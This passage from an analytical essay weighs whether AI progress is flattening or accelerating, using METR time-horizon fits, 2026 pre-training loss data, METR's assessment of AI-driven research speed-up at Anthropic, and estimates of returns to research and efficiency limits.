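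Even a measure of finished models can miss part of the field. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, starting at about the time reasoning models arrived. A single straight line best fit the fourth measure, which was built from a machine-learning test called WeirdML. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers hadn't aimed their recent training at such conditions, which may be why progress on it didn't speed up.

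### A sigmoid fitted to the time horizon

The most direct claim of flattening uses METR's time horizon, which has no built-in maximum. In its original paper, METR fitted an exponential to the data and found that the time horizon doubled every seven months. It also tried a sigmoid, an S-curve that grows almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its inflection point and then levels off towards a ceiling. METR reported that the inflection point of its fit lay far in the future.

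Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, repeated the exercise in February 2026 with 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released in November 2025. Their sigmoid had already passed its inflection point, on 6 June 2025. Its average squared error is about a twelfth of the exponential's.

That comparison is weaker evidence against the exponential than it sounds. Ge and colleagues chose the sigmoid that minimises the error in the horizon itself, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. If a model's true horizon is ten seconds, a curve that gives it a full minute is wrong by a factor of six but by only 50 seconds, which adds little to the total error. A 10 per cent miss on a model with a two-hour horizon is an error of 12 minutes. The sigmoid therefore mostly follows a handful of models from 2025. It also has three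 adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are not directly comparable, because each curve was chosen to minimise something different.

They also offer a richer version, in which a model's horizon is the quality of its base model multiplied by a boost from reasoning, and each factor follows its own sigmoid. The base sigmoid bends in November 2024, just after the first reasoning model, and the reasoning sigmoid bends in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then falls below it.

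Their explanation is that a product of staggered S-curves can look exponential for a long time, because one technology is rising quickly as another levels off. They prove this for a simplified case with evenly spaced technologies, in which growth ends once the last one levels off.

However, the simplified case doesn't quite match the record. In that case, every technology contributes to percentage growth until it is exhausted, so the growth rate can only step down. In METR's data, growth has sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's updated estimates, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, half the original figure. The fitted model can produce such a speed-up, but only because it adds reasoning as a new technology partway through.

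### Why early data can't fix the ceiling

The two sides could get such different inflection points from much the same measurements because of how a sigmoid behaves early on. With a ceiling C, a growth rate k and an inflection point at time t₀, it is

h(t) = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the curve is almost exactly C e^(−k t₀) e^(kt). Early data can therefore be used to estimate the product C e^(−k t₀), but not C and t₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point later by one doubling time gives almost the same early curve. Doing this ten times raises the ceiling about a thousandfold, and the curve still fits the early data.

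A sigmoid visibly bends only as it nears its ceiling. At a tenth of its ceiling, it is 10 per cent below the exponential it began as and is growing 10 per cent more slowly. The table shows other points on the curve for a horizon that initially doubled every four months.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the start | Months behind the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.1 |
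| 10% | 90% | 0.6 |
| 25% | 75% | 1.7 |
| 50% (inflection point) | 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 10% | 13 |

At the inflection point, the horizon is only one doubling below the exponential. METR's measurements of individual models are often less precise than that. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's estimate as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, a range of almost four doublings.

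Ge and colleagues are right that data up to 2025 couldn't rule out a plateau, but the same weakness applies to their own date. They say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a firm forecast, and that they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

### What later measurements showed

The single sigmoid's prediction soon failed. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. METR had put the leading models of mid-2025 at roughly one and a half to two hours, so an inflection there implies a ceiling of three or four hours. Even the bottom of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is above that. METR tested that model on a revised set of tasks, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable, but the revision can't explain a gap of that size.

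The two-part model is harder to judge because it diverges from the exponential only after July 2026, and by then METR was short of hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest in the set. According to Understanding AI, nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described the same difficulty in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

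Recent results count against one part of the model, in which base models have been past their inflection point since late 2024. Ge and colleagues thought the cost of scaling had become prohibitive, but OpenAI's base models improved faster in 2026 than at any other time in the published record.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers evidence on the other side, comparing the benchmark trend with OpenAI's data on its own staff's work. The length of those tasks that AI completes with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's trend implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can grade, while real work is messier. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast that infers months of autonomous work directly from METR's chart. But the task length still grew,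 and four months is a short record, so this isn't evidence of a plateau.

### Whether another method will turn up

The history since 2023 fits the idea that new methods take over from exhausted ones. Pre-training stalled, progress came from reasoning for about two years, and then pre-training picked up again. Moore's law also covered a series of quite different ways of making transistors smaller. For a forecast about the whole field, a flattening curve for one method matters only when no other method is ready to take over.

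Ge and colleagues accept the pattern but not the extrapolation. They argue that extending the exponential amounts to predicting that breakthroughs will keep coming, which the past decade's run of breakthroughs does not guarantee. They leave it to people who know the field to estimate the chance of another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

Their objection is strongest against forecasts that assume new methods arrive without research effort. The question of diminishing returns also applies to finding new methods. If each takes more research than the last, they will keep coming only while effort keeps growing. The estimates of r for whole fields already include the effect of past changes in method, so a forecaster who uses them and then adds an allowance for future breakthroughs counts breakthroughs twice.

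When nobody understands the mechanism behind a trend well enough, forecasters sometimes rely on how long trends usually last. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed that, if the present is a random moment in a trend's duration, a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of T/(T + Y) of lasting at least Y more. METR's data go back nearly eight years, so Gott's rule gives growth in the time horizon about an 80 per cent chance of continuing for another two years and a 50 per cent chance of continuing for another eight. The chance that it ends within a year is about 11 per cent.

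This is a useful corrective to the idea that an exponential must be about to end because all exponentials end. But the answer depends on whether we count years or doublings. Eight years at the original pace contain about 14 doublings. If doublings are the right unit, the even-odds point is 14 more doublings, which would take only about four years at the recent pace.

The rule also ignores what is known about the causes of the trend. Spending on AI computing power is now so large that its growth faces a limit that was far off in 2019, which could slow the trend. But AI now does some of the research, which could help sustain it. A forecaster who knows this should give the rule little weight, except as a check on a model that predicts a bend next year with certainty.

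Technologies in general are a poor guide too, because Sood and Tellis found that their performance improves in jumps and has long flat stretches. A forecaster who decided during a flat stretch that a technology had peaked would often have been wrong, as would one who expected the pace of a jump to continue.

### The 2026 fall in pre-training loss

That second mistake is possible with the most striking curve of 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

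No model can predict text perfectly, so loss has a floor, and its curve should flatten as models improve. A steepening curve is therefore stronger evidence of faster progress than it would be on a scale with no limit. OpenAI makes the related point that smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in ability as models approach the floor.

Nobody knows where the loss floor is, though, and estimates of progress depend on it. OpenAI reports that its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, compared with GPT-4's 0.91. Suppose the loss above the floor is inversely proportional to effective compute raised to the power 0.15, which is close to published estimates for language models. If the floor is 0.50, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 took about 20 times as much effective compute. If it is 0.65, the same fall took about 300 times as much. Both values are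 possible, since OpenAI expects to reach losses of 0.68 to 0.70 and the floor should be lower than that.

The ratio of seven also overstates the acceleration in 2026, because the earlier period includes the long stall. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were released a year apart according to METR's time-horizon data. Compared with that rate, OpenAI's base models have been improving about twice as fast, which is still a marked acceleration.

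Some people also doubt the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, the units a model predicts, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI says that the sample of code is small. None of these problems seems likely to produce the whole bend, since the token change came almost two years before it. Microsoft tested one of its own base models on the same sample and got 0.819, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

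There is more disagreement about what caused the bend than about whether it occurred. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that publicly known events explain most of the bend. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. A model known as Spud, from about March 2026, then put two years of accumulated research into use at once, and the company had a stock of unused computing power to exploit in quick succession. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out.

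OpenAI gives much the same account, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power and less to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. If that is right, a good part of the fall in 2026 came from research done in 2024 and 2025. Dividing the efficiency gained in 2026 by the effort added that year would then make r look too high, and the pace should drop back once the backlog of earlier research is used up. Pachocki thinks the pace may instead rise again, and that a burst of AI-made advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027.

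### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR examined the same question from inside a laboratory, working with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and publishing its assessment on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff.

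In return, Anthropic could remove anything from the public version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that its conclusions rest on redacted material, and it did. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

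The main public result uses Anthropic's capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analysis choices give between 1.1 and 2.9, and the same comparison across all developers gives 1.4. METR judges overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

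The estimate depends on models the public can't use. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 system card, and METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on LessWrong, redraws the graph with a single upward jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. This matches the points quite well. A jump from a larger model is a one-off gain, so the lasting acceleration would be somewhat smaller than 1.9. METR argues mainly against the view that there was only a jump.

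According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any comparison with that period, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. The pre-training stall makes the concern about slow growth quite believable.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Faisal adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, much less than outsiders had assumed. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI, again with great uncertainty, and thinks other causes were important in late 2025. If AI supplied 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, and AI multiplied that by about 1.6.

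Anthropic's staff gave much larger numbers in informal polls, where users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, but their results could be consistent with a company-wide speed-up of 1.6. If research effort follows the Cobb-Douglas form with a one-third share for researchers' labour, and λ is 0.6, then 12 times the labour makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. The close match is partly luck, but it illustrates how a large increase in individual productivity can speed up the laboratory's progress only modestly.

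METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration. It saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would halt progress in the next 12 months, and no strong diminishing returns. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Nearly all of that information is redacted, so readers can't verify the finding.

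The result surprised people who had reason to be well informed. METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A forecaster who had assumed a flattening curve should revise their forecast at least as much as METR's team and Greenblatt did.

### Faster progress is not the same as better returns

Returns to AI research could still be diminishing despite this evidence. Research effort has also been rising steeply, and enough extra effort can speed up a field even while its returns diminish.

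The Jones equation gives the size of the increase needed. Suppose that over one year efficiency rose fivefold and the pace of progress doubled. Research effort must then have grown by a factor of

2^(1/λ) × 5^(1/r)

The first part is needed for the faster pace, and the second makes up for the easy gains used up during the year. With λ at 0.6, the requirement is as follows.

| Returns to research | Growth in effort that would double the pace |
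|---|---|
| Difficulty doesn't rise at all (β = 0) | 3.2-fold |
| r = 2 | 7-fold |
| r = 1 | 16-fold |
| r = 0.5 | 79-fold |

All four rows describe the same acceleration on a plot of capability against time, so telling them apart requires knowing how much effort grew.

The known figures for growth in effort cover much of this range. If effort only tripled, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, difficulty has barely risen. If Anthropic's research computation grew about sevenfold, as its spending and falling chip prices suggest, r is near 2. Counting AI labour raises total effort and lowers r. Anthropic reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this and standard economic assumptions, Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher gets done. The conclusion also assumes that the code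 is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with it.

The table's entries also depend on its assumptions. If λ is 1, the four factors fall to 2, 4.5, 10 and 50. If growing computing power supplied half of the earlier progress and its contribution hasn't changed, better methods must have sped up threefold for total progress to double, and every entry roughly doubles. A forecaster could use these adjustments to defend almost any r between 0.8 and infinity.

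Better data on effort would help separate better returns from greater effort. The most useful record would give, for each quarter, the number of researchers, the computing operations used for experiments rather than final training runs, and the hours and tasks that AI agents took over. It would also need the date when researchers first developed each improvement, so that a backlog released in 2026 doesn't count as new work. At Anthropic, METR saw headcounts with progress attributed to particular staff, agent spending, and historical efficiency, which cover most of this list. The necessary data therefore probably exist, but they aren't public.

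Taking AI labour away for a while would be even more informative. Faisal describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that laboratories wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. The proposal is meant to improve safety, but if only some laboratories adopted it, or if the delay varied, researchers could compare the pace of progress with and without the newest AI labour.

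### How far away the limit is

Algorithmic efficiency can't improve forever, so some version of the S-curve must eventually be right. Davidson and Houlden estimate that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement will remain when AI takes over the research, which is a factor of between a million and ten million billion.

They reached that result in two steps. They first compared the computing power needed to train an AI system with what a person uses to learn the same abilities, because the human brain shows that learning can be very efficient. A common rough figure for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, which comes to 10²⁴ operations over 30 years, or about a billion seconds. They then asked how much better than a brain software could be, given that evolution worked under constraints that engineers don't have. To estimate this, they multiplied together several separate advantages, each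 of which is a judgment.

Anthropic's disclosure about training compute bears on the first step. A model trained with under 10²⁶ operations has used at most 100 times the brain's lifetime total, so it would be at most two orders of magnitude less efficient than a person if it could do everything a person can. It can't yet, and estimates of the brain's total could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. Even so, anyone defending the upper half of the range now has to get most of it from the second step, where the evidence is weakest.

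If efficiency grew tenfold a year, 6 orders of magnitude of improvement would take 6 years and 16 would take 16. At threefold a year, they would take about 13 and 34 years. A limit at the low end of that range could therefore matter to forecasts for the early 2030s, or for much earlier years if progress speeds up.

Flattening would be very hard to detect early. In Davidson and Houlden's model, where r falls steadily towards zero at the limit, a year of tenfold growth would lower r from 1.2 to 1.0 if the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away, and to about 1.1 if it is 16. Estimates of r are too imprecise to reveal a change of that size for several years.
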